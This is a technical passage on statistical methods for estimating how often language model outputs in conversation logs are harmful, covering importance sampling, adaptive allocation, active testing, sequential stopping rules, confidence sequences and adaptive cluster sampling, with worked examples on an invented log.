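In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first showed why sampling a few answers per request isn't enough. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests without trying to bypass the training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most predictable answer to each request, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times with normal randomness, 74% got at least one.

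Ten thousand answers per prompt is expensive, so the researchers built an unsafe version of each model by adding a vector to its internal activations that makes harmful answers more likely. They sampled answers from the unsafe version, had a judge model label them, and gave each one a weight:

(probability that the original model writes this answer)/(probability that the unsafe version writes it).

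The average of weight times label is an unbiased estimate for the original model, by the same proof as for Hansen–Hurwitz. It also has the same danger, because an answer that the unsafe version rarely writes can have an enormous weight. To limit the weights, the researchers could blend the unsafe version's next-word probabilities with the original's, or use the unsafe version only for the first few words and let the original finish. They chose among these settings by testing them on a tenth of the requests.

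The estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary answers while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. In the paper's example, 500 answers are used to estimate a chance of around 1 in 10,000 that an answer is harmful. The comparison is weakest for chances this small, because 10,000 ordinary answers contain only about one harmful answer.

An estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to another. When the researchers reworded requests without trying to break the model's defences, the chance of a harmful output often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand.

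Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, not the unsafe version, in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. Their program generates many answers in parallel and pauses at set points to group the unfinished ones, using the model's internal activations early on and a harm score later. It copies answers in promising groups, drops some in crowded ones, and adjusts the answers' weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. The estimate is unbiased however the program forms the groups. On a Llama prompt about illegal goods, ordinary sampling estimated a 0.25% chance of harm. The method gave 0.31% from 1,024 samples, compared with 0.57% for Angell and colleagues' method. These are averages of only five runs.

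The researchers also tested widening the definition of harm after sampling, by lowering the harm threshold for a story-writing model and reusing the old samples. Under the widest definition, the true rate was about 29 in 100,000. The best versions of weighted ensemble sampling gave estimates within about 2% of this. The method that uses an unsafe version of the model estimated only 12 in 100,000, because its samples were concentrated on the original kind of harm.

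Both methods need access to the model's internals, which an outside auditor with only a log doesn't have. Neither accounts for how often users send each prompt. A developer could combine the two kinds of sampling by drawing prompts at random from the log and estimating the chance of harm for each. How much this helps depends on how the harm is spread across prompts. If 100,000 of the million conversations open with a prompt that has a 1% chance of producing harm, a random 2,000 prompts include about 200 of these. With accurate estimates for each prompt, the standard error of the expected prevalence falls from 0.071 to about 0.007 percentage points. If the harm comes from 1,000 prompts that always produce it, the sample contains about two of them, and the standard error stays at 0.071 percentage points.

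## Letting early labels guide later sampling and stopping

In all the designs so far, the auditor fixes each conversation's chance of selection before anyone starts reading. But reviewers read over days or weeks, and their first labels could improve the rest of the sample. An auditor can use early labels to move reads from one stratum to another, to have a model pick the next conversation, or to decide when to stop. People call all of these adaptive sampling, but they work differently and go wrong in different ways. (Reading the neighbours of a harmful conversation is adaptive too, and comes later.)

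### The trap in a small pilot

The obvious way to estimate the standard deviations for Neyman allocation is to read and label a small pilot sample from each stratum. These estimates then determine how to divide the remaining reads among the strata.

Suppose the auditor of the invented log starts by reading 100 flagged and 100 unflagged conversations. About four of the flagged ones are harmful. 98% of the time, none of the unflagged ones are, so their estimated standard deviation is zero and the formula assigns all 1,800 remaining reads to the flagged stratum. The final split is 1,900 flagged reads and 100 unflagged ones, the same as when an auditor overrates the classifier, and it produces the same misleadingly precise estimate of about 0.08%. That estimate misses the 200 harmful conversations that were unflagged, a fifth of all harmful conversations in the log.

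In the other 2% of cases, the pilot contains an unflagged positive, and the formula allocates about 1,730 of the remaining reads to the unflagged stratum. Those extra reads lower the rate estimated from the pilot. Averaged over all possible pilots, the estimate is about 815 harmful conversations instead of 1,000, so adapting the allocation biases the estimate downward. A bigger pilot isn't a realistic fix, since it would take about 14,700 reads to have a 95% chance of seeing even one unflagged positive.

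Economists know this problem from experiments that compare a treated group with a control group. Yamin (2026) points out in *When and How to Pilot* that if all the pilot outcomes in one group are equal, the plug-in formula assigns that group no further observations. For a yes-or-no outcome with rate q and a pilot of M people per group, this happens in a given group with probability qᴹ + (1 − q)ᴹ. In simulations based on four field experiments, a pilot of 30 made the average loss of precision infinite in six of nine settings.

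A small pilot can make the final estimate less precise than an equal split would, even when none of the pilot's estimates are zero. Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, compared the plug-in formula with an equal split. With normally distributed outcomes and a pilot of 20, the formula does worse whenever the ratio of the two standard deviations is between 0.70 and 1.43. A pilot of 50 narrows that range to 0.81 to 1.23. In their setting, a perfect allocation can at most halve the variance of an equal split, while a bad one can increase it without limit.

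The range is wider for outcomes with high kurtosis, where much of the variation comes from a few extreme values. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, while the yes-or-no labels in the invented log have a kurtosis of 23 in the flagged stratum and about 4,900 in the unflagged one. Rare harms are therefore close to the worst case for estimating a variance from a pilot.

One simple repair, used in Cai and Rafi's version of the formula, is to split the remaining sample equally if either group's estimated variance is zero. Yamin's more general rule calculates a confidence interval for each group's standard deviation and puts the midpoints into Neyman's formula. A pilot of 100 that finds no harm is consistent with a harm rate of several percent, so the midpoint for the unflagged group stays well above zero. Giving each group a fixed minimum share of the sample also prevents the worst outcomes,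 but Yamin shows that no single minimum works well for both small and large pilots.

### Drawing plausible variances

A program can reconsider the allocation after every label instead of fixing it after a pilot. The simplest method is to estimate each stratum's variance from the labels so far, then take the next label from the stratum where it seems to reduce the overall variance most. This greedy rule has the same problem, because it never samples again from a stratum whose estimated variance is zero, so a mistaken estimate of zero is never corrected.

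Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, avoid this by drawing a random but plausible variance for each stratum before every read. The draw for stratum h is

(ν₀s₀² + (n_h − 1)s_h²)/χ²,

where n_h is the number of reads so far, s_h² is the variance of their labels, s₀² is a starting guess and ν₀ is the number of reads that the guess counts for. The χ² is a random number from a chi-squared distribution with ν₀ + n_h − 1 degrees of freedom. The program multiplies each draw by N_h²/(n_h(n_h + 1)), where N_h is the size of the stratum, and reads next from the stratum with the highest result. With few reads the draws vary widely, so a neglected stratum sooner or later gets a high one.

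In the invented log, the starting guess is the variance of all 200 pilot labels, with ν₀ = 2. If the pilot finds no harmful unflagged conversations, the variance draws for the unflagged stratum are around 0.0004, about twice the true variance, and that stratum's result is about 24 times the flagged stratum's. The program therefore keeps sampling unflagged conversations. If it never finds a harmful one, it ends with about 1,180 unflagged reads. The table compares this rule with the others after a pilot with four flagged positives and no unflagged ones. The standard errors, in percentage points, are for a design with the same numbers of reads chosen in advance.

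| Rule after the pilot | Flagged reads in all | Unflagged reads in all | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pilot variances at face value | 1,900 | 100 | 0.140 |
| Equal split if a variance is zero | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.046 |
| Midpoints of confidence intervals | 170 | 1,830 | 0.044 |
| TS-Neyman | about 820 | about 1,180 | 0.043 |
| Neyman with the true variances | 437 | 1,563 | 0.040 |

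The safe rules divide the reads very differently but have nearly the same standard error. The exact division matters less than continuing to read the unflagged stratum, which they all do.

Morikawa and colleagues tested the method on an artificial population of 100,000 items in five strata, with error rates from 2% to 35% and budgets from 100 to 2,000 labels. The method's squared error was never more than about 15% above that of Neyman allocation with the true variances. Compared with that same allocation, the squared error was 4 to 38 times as large with a pilot and the plug-in formula, and 5 to 79 times as large with the greedy rule.

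Another test replayed the methods on real online comments to estimate how often a text classifier misjudged them. It divided the comments into five equal strata by the classifier's confidence, and the error rate fell from 31% in the least confident stratum to 2% in the most confident. The table shows each method's squared error as a multiple of the squared error obtained using the true variances.

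| Labels | Equal allocation | Pilot, then plug-in | Greedy | TS-Neyman |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1.01 | 1.32 | 1.79 | 0.90 |
| 400 | 1.08 | 3.29 | 6.21 | 1.00 |
| 2,000 | 1.21 | 15.73 | 33.60 | 1.08 |

The 0.90 is probably due to chance, since the table averages over 500 replays. The plug-in rules fall further behind as the budget grows because extra labels don't correct the estimate for a stratum the rules no longer sample. TS-Neyman has a modest advantage over equal allocation, at 7% to 14% for most budgets. Every stratum had an error rate of at least 2%, about 100 times the rate of harm in the invented log's unflagged stratum, so the tests provide little evidence about harms that rare. Morikawa and colleagues recommend combining the method with a minimum quota for each stratum.

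TS-Neyman doesn't remove the bias completely. If a stratum's early reads include a positive, the program reads more of that stratum and the later reads bring the high early rate down, whereas if they include none, it reads less and the low rate goes uncorrected. In the invented log, this makes the estimate a few percent too low on average. The bias disappears as the number of reads grows, but 2,000 reads are too few to eliminate it for a harm this rare.

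Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, remove the bias entirely. They calculate one estimate from the pilot and another from the fresh reads, then combine them with a weight chosen before seeing any labels. The pilot estimate is unbiased, and so is the fresh one, whatever the pilot showed, as long as every stratum gets at least one fresh read, so their combination is unbiased too. In the invented log, the best weight for the estimate from a pilot of 100 reads per stratum is about 0.08. If the auditor then divided the other 1,800 reads optimally among the strata, the standard error would be 0.041 points, so the correction adds almost nothing to the standard error.

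Shen and colleagues apply this to benchmarks where a model attempts each task many times and some tasks have more variable results than others. They estimate the variances of all the tasks together, so that a task with only failures in the pilot still gets a variance estimate above zero. Compared with giving every task the same number of attempts, this cut the variance of the estimate by 13% on average with 8 attempts per task and by 34% with 64. Using the true variances would have cut it by about 60%, so the method missed much of the possible gain even with 64 attempts.

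### Choosing conversations one at a time

In active testing, which Kossen and colleagues proposed in 2021, a program picks individual items instead of strata. A second model, called the surrogate, predicts the label of each unread item, and the program is more likely to pick items where these predictions suggest the tested model will fail. The program can update the surrogate after each label.

The plain average of the labels is then too high, because the program looks for failures. Dividing each label by the item's inclusion probability would normally correct this, but here that probability depends on which items the program happened to read earlier and what their labels were, so nobody can calculate it without knowing the labels of unread items. The program does know the chance with which it picked each item at the moment of picking. Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2021 that this is enough.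 Their levelled unbiased risk estimator, or LURE, multiplies the m-th label by

v_m = 1 + ((N − M)/(N − m)) × (1/((N − m + 1)q_m) − 1)

and averages the results. Here N is the number of items, M is the number of reads and q_m is the chance with which the program picked the m-th item from those still unread.

To see why this works, suppose the program has already read m − 1 items. The next label divided by q_m is an unbiased estimate of the number of harmful items among the rest. Adding the number already found gives an unbiased estimate of the total, regardless of which items were read earlier. LURE is a weighted average of the M estimates, one from each read. If every unread item has the same chance at each step, all the v_m equal 1 and LURE is the plain average of the labels. If the log is much larger than the sample, v_m is close to 1/(Nq_m), the weight in the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator.

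Suppose a log contains three conversations, one of them harmful, and the program reads two. It picks the harmful one first with probability 1/2. If it picks a harmless one instead, it uses that label to update its sampling and picks the harmful one second with probability 3/4. The plain average of the two labels has an expected value of 44%, although the true rate is 33%. With LURE, the estimate is 42% if the harmful conversation comes first, 33% if it comes second and 0% if it doesn't appear. These outcomes have probabilities of 1/2, 3/8 and 1/8, so the expected value of the LURE estimate is exactly one third.

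Retraining a surrogate after each label takes a lot of compute when the models are large. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) instead used a language model as the surrogate, with a few labelled examples in its prompt, and never updated it. They estimated the average loss of versions of Llama 2 on four text classification tasks, with up to 400 labels. The typical estimation error was 32% lower than with simple random sampling, and a surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked well for testing a model with 70 billion.

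The method performed poorly in one case, which the researchers traced to wrong labels in the data set. The surrogate was probably confident about many of the mislabeled items, so the program rarely picked them, and each one it did pick had both a large loss and a large weight. A harmful conversation that looks harmless would cause the same problem. The researchers' bootstrap method for estimating the error from a single run may not reveal this problem. Its 95% intervals covered the true error 88% of the time in their tests, but if a sample contained no positives, as can happen with a rare harm, the bootstrap would report zero error.

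Later results are less encouraging. Liu and colleagues, who developed the approximate Neyman allocation for language model tests, also adapted LURE in two ways to tasks where models write out full answers. Neither version beat simple random sampling on any of four benchmarks. They blame the weights, which become very large where the surrogate is confident and the tested model isn't. Better measures of uncertainty didn't help, so they switched to stratified sampling, where all items in a group share one weight.

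When harm is rare, a surrogate also has few harmful examples to learn from. Even with Neyman allocation, an auditor who reads 2,000 conversations from the invented log finds about 18 harmful ones, nearly all of them already flagged by the classifier. Training on these could improve the surrogate's predictions for the kinds of harm the classifier catches, but would hardly help with the harm the classifier misses.

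### When the labels decide when to stop

Suppose an auditor reads random conversations until the first harmful one appears, then reports one divided by the number read. In the invented log, where the true rate is 0.1%, this estimate averages 0.69%. For a prevalence of p, the exact average is

p × ln(1/p)/(1 − p).

The auditor reads 1,000 conversations on average, but one divided by the number read is much too high when the harmful conversation comes early. About 1% of auditors find one within ten reads and report a rate of at least 10%, and their reports account for more than two fifths of the average reported rate. The same bias arises when a team hears of a shocking transcript, checks how many conversations people had read before finding it, and reports one divided by that number.

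In 1945 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a remedy now known as inverse sampling. The auditor chooses a number of positives to find, r, which must be at least two, and reads outputs until finding that many. If that takes K reads, the estimate is (r − 1)/(K − 1), which is exactly unbiased. The formula leaves the last read out of both counts because the auditor always stops on a positive.

For a rare harm, the relative standard error of this estimate is close to 1/√(r − 2) whatever the prevalence. With ten positives, it is about 35%. The auditor can therefore plan for a given relative precision without guessing the prevalence, but can't know in advance how long the reading will take. In the invented log, ten positives take 10,000 reads on average, five times the budget, and the middle 95% of auditors would need between about 4,800 and 17,100. If the harm were ten times rarer, they would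 need ten times as many. Inverse sampling is practical in the flagged stratum, where ten positives take about 250 reads.

### Intervals that allow a look at any time

Stopping early also invalidates ordinary confidence intervals. Suppose the true prevalence is exactly 0.15% and an auditor hopes to announce that it is lower. If the auditor checks the 95% upper bound once, after 2,000 reads, it will be below 0.15% only if there are no positives, which happens 5% of the time. An auditor who checks the bound after every read and stops as soon as it is below 0.15% will make the false announcement about 11% of the time within 5,200 reads, and more often if the reading continues.

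A confidence sequence solves this problem. It gives a new range after every read, and with 95% probability all the ranges contain the true value. The auditor can therefore stop at any time and for any reason. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026), a paper on checking the labels of data sets, traces the idea to Darling and Robbins in 1967.

One way to build a confidence sequence is to imagine a gambler who bets against a possible prevalence p₀. The gambler starts with a fortune of 1 and bets on each label at odds that would be fair if p₀ were the true prevalence. If it is, the gambler's expected fortune stays at 1, and by Ville's inequality, the chance that the fortune ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor rules out p₀ once the fortune reaches 20, and the range consists of every value not yet ruled out.

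The gambler can spread the money over many rival prevalences q. After x positives in n reads, the fortune is the average, over the chosen distribution of q, of

(q/p₀)ˣ × ((1 − q)/(1 − p₀))ⁿ⁻ˣ.

Suppose the auditor expects a prevalence around 0.1% and chooses the distribution Beta(1, 1,000), which has that average. Two positives in 2,000 reads then give a range of 0.0065% to 0.42%, compared with 0.012% to 0.36% for the exact interval. Allowing the auditor to stop at any time makes the range about 20% wider. With no positives, the upper bound is 0.20% instead of the 0.15% from the rule of three. The guarantee still holds if the auditor's guess is poor, but the range is wider. For example, with a uniform distribution from 0% to 100%, the upper bound for two positives rises to 0.77%.

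A confidence sequence keeps the range valid under early stopping but doesn't correct the point estimate. An auditor who finds the first harmful conversation on the tenth read and stops there would still estimate 10%, but the range would run from about 0.005% to 65%.

These methods also work with unequal and changing chances of selection, provided the program fixes each item's chance before it receives the label. For example, *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) gives an algorithm for items that arrive one by one. At first every item has the same chance of getting a human label. The program then adjusts the chances using earlier labels and the verdicts of LLM judges, and the auditor stops when the range reaches a target width.

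*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) gives ranges that are valid however the items for human review are chosen, but its method assumes a variance of 0.25, the largest possible for scores between 0 and 1. For a rare harm with a prevalence of 0.1%, the labels have a variance of about 0.001, so this assumption would make the range about 16 times wider than necessary. It is also unclear how much adaptive selection helps. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses it but cites an analysis suggesting that giving every item an equal chance of selection may work about as well.

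### Sampling for a decision

Often the auditor needs the estimate only to make a decision, such as whether a new model is safe enough to release. In November 2026, Zhou, Xie and Liu showed in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* that the best way to sample for a decision can be very different from the best way to sample for an estimate. They studied whether an update raises, lowers or barely changes the accuracy of a model's answers, but the reasoning also applies to harm.

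The method, SOLD, uses the gambler's approach. A language model first predicts how the old and new versions compare on every prompt. SOLD then picks prompts for people to label, bets on the results and stops when one of the possible decisions has enough support. The probability of a wrong decision is at most 5%, however long the labelling goes on.

Each bet has to be small enough that even the worst possible label can't put the gambler in debt. Neyman allocation rarely picks prompts with confident predictions, so those prompts have large weights. Because a surprising label on one of them would cause a large loss, the gambler has to keep every bet small, even if no such label ever comes up.

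Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with two prompts. For the first, the language model is 99% sure that only the new version answers correctly. For the second, it gives each version a 40% chance of being the only correct one. Neyman allocation labels the first prompt about a sixth as often as the second. But the first prompt's result could fall further below its prediction, and the prompt has a larger weight, so it limits the bets about eleven times as much as the second. SOLD therefore makes each prompt's chance of selection at least proportional to how far its result could fall below the prediction.

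In simulations, Neyman allocation needed on average 6.5 times as many labels as SOLD. In a replay of real model updates on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, it needed 9.5 times as many. It performed worse as the predictions became more accurate, and in the hardest simulated case, raising their accuracy from 93.3% to 99.9% increased the labels it needed from 1,426 to 2,743. Picking prompts with equal chances and still using the predictions to correct the estimate needed only 1.16 times as many labels as SOLD in the simulations and 1.36 times as many on MMLU-Pro. Equal-chance sampling was therefore a much safer default than Neyman allocation for this kind of decision.

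The gap is smaller in the invented log, but the best design still changes. Suppose the auditor must show that the prevalence is below 0.3%, with at most a 5% chance of claiming this when it is false. The number of reads needed is roughly ln(20) divided by the average amount each read adds to the logarithm of the gambler's fortune. The table assumes the best possible bets, which a real auditor could only approximate.

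| Share of reads that are flagged | Standard error with 2,000 reads, in points | Reads needed to show less than 0.3% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% (simple random) | 0.071 | about 3,300 |
| 8% | 0.045 | about 2,200 |
| 22% (Neyman) | 0.040 | about 2,500 |
| 90% | 0.099 | about 19,400 |

The best design for this decision uses about 8% of the reads on flagged conversations, compared with 22% in the best design for estimation. The unflagged stratum could contain a large amount of undetected harm, so the auditor has to read more of it to rule that out. An auditor who needs both an estimate and a decision could use the 8% design, whose standard error is only about 12% above the minimum.

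## Reading the neighbours of a harmful conversation

An auditor who finds a harmful conversation will want to know what else the same user asked and whether other people sent the same prompt. Harmful conversations tend to come in groups, so reading these related conversations is a good way to find more of them. However, with yes-or-no labels, it almost never improves the estimate of prevalence.

### Links in a log

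Conversations in a log can be linked in several ways. They may come from the same user. They may start with nearly identical prompts, as happens when people copy a trick for getting round a model's safety training from a forum. They may have similar embeddings, which are lists of numbers a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. In logs of AI agents, one agent may reply to another, or two agents may use the same tool or open the same malicious web page.

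The auditor has to fix the rule for which conversations count as neighbours before anyone reads. The rule has to be symmetric, meaning that if A is a neighbour of B, then B is a neighbour of A. "Every embedding within a fixed distance" is symmetric, but "the ten closest embeddings" is not, because an unusual conversation may be close to one that has ten closer neighbours of its own.

The size of the groups depends on the kind of link. In the one-week version of the invented log, 400 users had the 1,000 harmful conversations, so linking by user gives groups of two or three. Linking by copied prompt could give groups of hundreds. Suppose the links divide the 1,000 harmful conversations into ten groups of 100, and each group also has 260 harmless neighbours, such as conversations in which the model refused a similar prompt.

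### Adaptive cluster sampling

Thompson (1989), in *Adaptive Cluster Sampling*, showed how to search near the cases a sample finds and still get unbiased estimates. The auditor chooses a condition, here that a conversation is harmful, and draws a simple random sample, called the initial sample. Whenever a conversation meets the condition, reviewers read all its neighbours. If any of those are harmful, they read the neighbours of those too, and continue until they find no more harmful conversations.

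Harmful conversations connected in this way form a network, and finding any one of them leads the reviewers to all the others. The harmless neighbours around a network are its edge units, and finding one does not lead the reviewers to any other conversations. Any other harmless conversation counts as a network of one.

The raw share of harmful conversations among all those read is far higher than the rate in the logs. If reviewers find one harmful conversation in their first 1,500, they also read the other 99 in its group and the 260 edge units. They have then read 1,859 conversations, and 100 of them (5.4%) are harmful.

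The usual correction is to divide each label by its inclusion probability, but the auditor can't calculate that for an edge unit, which may also border networks that nobody has found. Thompson therefore ignores edge units unless they were in the initial sample, and modifies the two standard estimators accordingly. The modified Hansen–Hurwitz estimator is

(1/n₁) × Σ ȳ_k,

where n₁ is the size of the initial sample and ȳ_k is the average value in the network of the k-th initial conversation. The modified Horvitz–Thompson estimator is

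(1/N) × Σ Y_j/α_j, with α_j ≈ 1 − (1 − m_j/N)^n₁.

The sum runs over the distinct networks that the initial sample hits. Y_j is the total of the values in network j, m_j is the network's size, and α_j is the chance that the initial sample hits it at least once. The auditor can calculate α_j because the reviewers have read the whole network and so know m_j.

Thompson's smallest example has five units in a row with values 1, 0, 2, 10 and 1,000, and the condition for adding a unit's neighbours is a value of at least 5. Suppose the initial sample contains the 1 and the 1,000. The 1,000 meets the condition, so the sample expands to include the 10. The 10 also meets it, so the sample expands to include the 2, which is an edge unit because it does not meet the condition. The 10 and the 1,000 form a network with a mean of 505. The Hansen–Hurwitz version averages 1 and 505, which gives 253. The Horvitz–Thompson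 version uses the chance of selection, which is 0.4 for the 1 and 0.7 for the network, so the estimate is (1/0.4 + 1,010/0.7)/5, or about 289.

Both estimators average 202.6, the true mean, over all ten possible samples. Their variances are 22,862 and 17,418, compared with 24,359 for a simple random sample with the same average number of units.

### Why yes-or-no labels gain so little

The Hansen–Hurwitz version works in that example because it replaces an extreme value, 1,000, with a network average of 505. With yes-or-no labels and "harmful" as the condition, averaging changes nothing, because every label in a network of harmful conversations is already 1. Every harmless conversation in the initial sample contributes 0. The estimate therefore equals the share of harmful conversations in the initial sample, and the extra reads add no precision.

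The Horvitz–Thompson version is slightly more precise, because it counts each group once even if the initial sample hits it twice. With 1,500 initial reads, the chance of hitting a given group of 100 is about 13.9%, and each group found adds about 717 to the estimated number of harmful conversations. The variance of this estimate is about 10 × 717² × 0.139 × 0.861, so the standard error is about 786 conversations, or 0.079 percentage points.

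| Design | Reads, on average | Standard error, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial sample only | 1,500 | 0.082 |
| With neighbours, Hansen–Hurwitz | 2,000 | 0.082 |
| With neighbours, Horvitz–Thompson | 2,000 | 0.079 |
| Simple random sample | 2,000 | 0.071 |

Most of the 500 extra reads are edge units, but the design would gain nothing even without them. The other group members would add about 138 reads to the initial 1,500, and 1,638 random reads have a standard error of 0.078 points. Thompson also refines both estimators by averaging over all the initial samples that would have led to the same reads, but this changes little or nothing when the labels are yes-or-no.

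A rough calculation gives the initial sample size needed for following links to be worthwhile. Let H be the number of harmful conversations in the log and m the size of each group. Counting repeated hits only once lowers the variance by a share of about n₁m/(2N). Following the links adds about mH/N reads for each initial read, and using those reads on randomly chosen conversations instead would lower the variance by a share of about mH/N. Following links therefore lowers the variance more only if n₁ is more than 2H, which is 2,000 initial reads in the invented log, not counting reads of edge units.

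The rule fails when a group is so large that the initial sample will probably include some of it. If all 1,000 harmful conversations formed one group with no edge units, about 1,280 initial reads would lead to an average of 2,000 reads in total, and the standard error would be 0.062 percentage points instead of 0.071. Even then, the estimate would be either zero or about 1,385 harmful conversations, although reviewers who found the group would know that it contained exactly 1,000.

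The number of reads is also hard to plan. In the example with ten groups, 22% of auditors find no harmful conversation and stop at 1,500 reads, while 42% find two or more groups and need over 2,200. Some designs stop the search after a set number of steps, but *Adaptive rectangular sampling*, a paper published by Statistics Canada, reports that the researchers who introduced this limit used a biased estimator with it.

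### Counts, severity and river mussels

The design is more useful when the auditor wants to estimate a quantity that varies within groups, such as the number of harmful turns or a severity score. Hariharan, Gallucci and Heberer (2013), in *Estimation of relative efficiency of adaptive cluster vs traditional sampling designs*, set out the condition for an improvement in a study of shark catches in California. For a large log, it says that the Hansen–Hurwitz version beats simple random sampling if

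share of the variance that lies within networks > share of the reads that come from following links.

For yes-or-no labels, the left side is zero. Suppose instead that the auditor wants the average number of harmful turns per conversation, and that in each group of 100 conversations, 90 have one harmful turn and ten have six. About half of the variance is within groups, while only a quarter of the 2,000 reads come from following links. The estimate's variance is a third lower than with 2,000 random reads.

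Thompson compared the two cases using three populations on a grid of 400 squares. The first had 190 objects in 21 squares. The second was the same population, but Thompson recorded only whether each square was occupied. The third had 189 objects in nine squares, with 168 of them in two. The table shows the variance of the Horvitz–Thompson version divided by the variance of a simple random sample with the same average number of squares.

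| Initial sample | Counts, 21 squares occupied | Same squares, yes or no | Counts, nine squares occupied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.89 | 1.72 | 0.34 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| 200 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

With yes-or-no values, the design breaks even at an initial sample of about 50, which is roughly the rule's 2 × 21 plus an allowance for edge units. The favourable figures in the last row come from an initial sample of half the population. An auditor who reads 1,500 of a million conversations samples a far smaller fraction than even the first row, where yes-or-no values make the variance 72% higher.

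In *Adaptive and unequal probability survey designs for environmental management*, Brown, Salehi and colleagues (2011) add that the design works best when networks are small and the final sample isn't much larger than the initial one. They recommend a strict condition and a narrow definition of a neighbour. The groups' locations should also be unknown in advance. If the auditor already knows which prompts people are copying, putting those prompts in their own stratum is simpler and keeps the number of reads fixed.

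Freshwater mussels are rare and live in patches, so biologists hoped adaptive cluster sampling would suit them, but the results are mixed. In *Can Adaptive Cluster Sampling Improve Ontario Mussel Species at Risk Monitoring?*, Reid, LeBaron and Morris (2018) used complete counts from two river sites to simulate surveys of eight species. In every case, adaptive sampling was less accurate and less efficient than simple random sampling. In the worst cases, its estimates were 9% to 18% too low. The estimators are unbiased in theory, so part of this error may come from how the simulation applied them. The species were also only moderately clustered, which puts the design at a disadvantage.

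Foxfoot, Cushway and colleagues (2025) are more positive about adaptive cluster sampling. In *Evaluating freshwater mussel sampling methodologies using a simulation model*, they conclude that it may be more efficient when mussels are scarce, though the effort is hard to plan.

These designs also depend on reviewers recognising harmful conversations. In *Effect of imperfect detectability on adaptive and conventional sampling*, Smith (2010) found that the advantage of adaptive sampling shrinks as surveyors miss more of the mussels. Similarly, reviewers who miss a harmful conversation may never examine the others in its group, or may split a network in two and then calculate the wrong inclusion probability for each half.

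### Finding cases

Following links works well for finding harmful conversations. In the example with ten groups, about 138 of the 500 extra conversations read (28%) are harmful, compared with 4% of flagged conversations and 0.1% of the whole log.

An auditor can use the flags to find some harmful conversations, then follow the links from those to the rest of their groups. If the classifier catches 80 of the 100 harmful conversations in each group and reviewers can read 2,000 conversations, they might start with 400 flagged ones. About 16 of these will be harmful, and those 16 will belong to about eight of the ten groups. The remaining 1,600 reads are enough to cover more than four of these groups completely, including edge units, and bring the total to over 440 harmful conversations. Reading 2,000 flagged conversations instead would find about 80. Following the links also reaches the 20 harmful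 conversations in each group that the classifier missed.

Ecologists have seen the same difference between finding and estimating. Smith, Rogala and colleagues (2011) compared designs for surveying mussels in the upper Mississippi. Precision depended mainly on the number of mussels, their distribution and the sample size, but adaptive designs were more likely to sample occupied spots. *A brief review and guidance on the spatiotemporal sampling designs* recommends adaptive sampling for collecting as many mosquitoes as possible, for example for genetic analysis.

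Leaving empty areas early also helps. Salehi and Smith (2021), in *Adaptive two-stage inverse sampling design to estimate density, abundance, and occupancy*, propose a design in which surveyors leave an area after a preset number of empty units but keep sampling if they find a rare unit. This design usually finds more rare units than conventional sampling and still has an unbiased estimator. An auditor could treat each topic or prompt template as an area.

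A developer can use the cases to train a better classifier, close the accounts behind an attack or work out what a harmful prompt has in common with its variants. But nearly all of those 440 conversations come from five groups, so they may show little more than five different problems. The search starts from flagged conversations, so it would also miss a group that has none and isn't linked to the others.

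The search does give a firm lower limit on the rate. If reviewers have found 440 harmful conversations in a log of a million, the prevalence is at least 0.044%, with no sampling error. A simple random sample of 2,000 with two positives gives a lower limit of only 0.012%. However, the search can't provide an upper limit, because it doesn't cover most of the log.

It therefore makes sense to divide the budget in advance. The auditor estimates the rate from the random sample alone, then uses the rest of the budget to follow links from any harmful conversation, however it was found. The two sets of labels need to stay in separate files so that nobody averages them by mistake.

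### Several conversations from each user

Sometimes the auditor uses cluster sampling from the start, drawing groups at random, such as users, and reading some or all of the conversations in each. This can save time, because a reviewer who has worked out what a user is doing can judge that user's next conversation faster. But conversations from one user tend to be alike, so the tenth adds less information than the first.

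Let ρ be the correlation between the labels of two conversations from the same user. If the labels have variance σ², the sum of m labels from one user has variance mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ², because each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs adds a covariance of ρσ². For independent labels the sum would have variance mσ². The ratio of the two is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The design effect is the variance of an estimate divided by the variance from a simple random sample with the same number of reads. Dividing the number of reads by the design effect gives the number of independent reads that would produce an equally precise estimate.

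Suppose that the auditor reads ten conversations from each of 200 users and that ρ is 0.2. For a rare harm, this means that if one of a user's conversations is harmful, about 20% of that user's others are too. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the 2,000 reads are worth about 714 independent ones. The standard error rises from 0.071 to 0.118 points. An auditor who ignores the grouping will report an interval that should be about 1.7 times as wide. (If some users are more active than others, their conversations also need larger weights, since ten reads then stand for a longer history.)

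The same formula applies to turns. Suppose every conversation in the one-week log has five turns, and half of the harmful conversations have one harmful turn and half have two. The correlation between turns in a conversation is then about 0.17 and the design effect about 1.7, so the 10,000 turns in 2,000 randomly chosen conversations give about as precise an estimate as 6,000 independent turns.

Whether grouping is worthwhile depends on how much time it saves. Ecologists who survey farmland face a similar choice. *Integrating spatial and ecological information into comprehensive biodiversity monitoring on agricultural land* explains that plots close together save travel but tend to be similar. Suppose the reviewers have 6,000 minutes, and need three minutes to understand a new user's situation and another three to read each conversation.

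| Conversations per user | Users | Reads | Equivalent independent reads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 667 | 1,333 | 1,111 |
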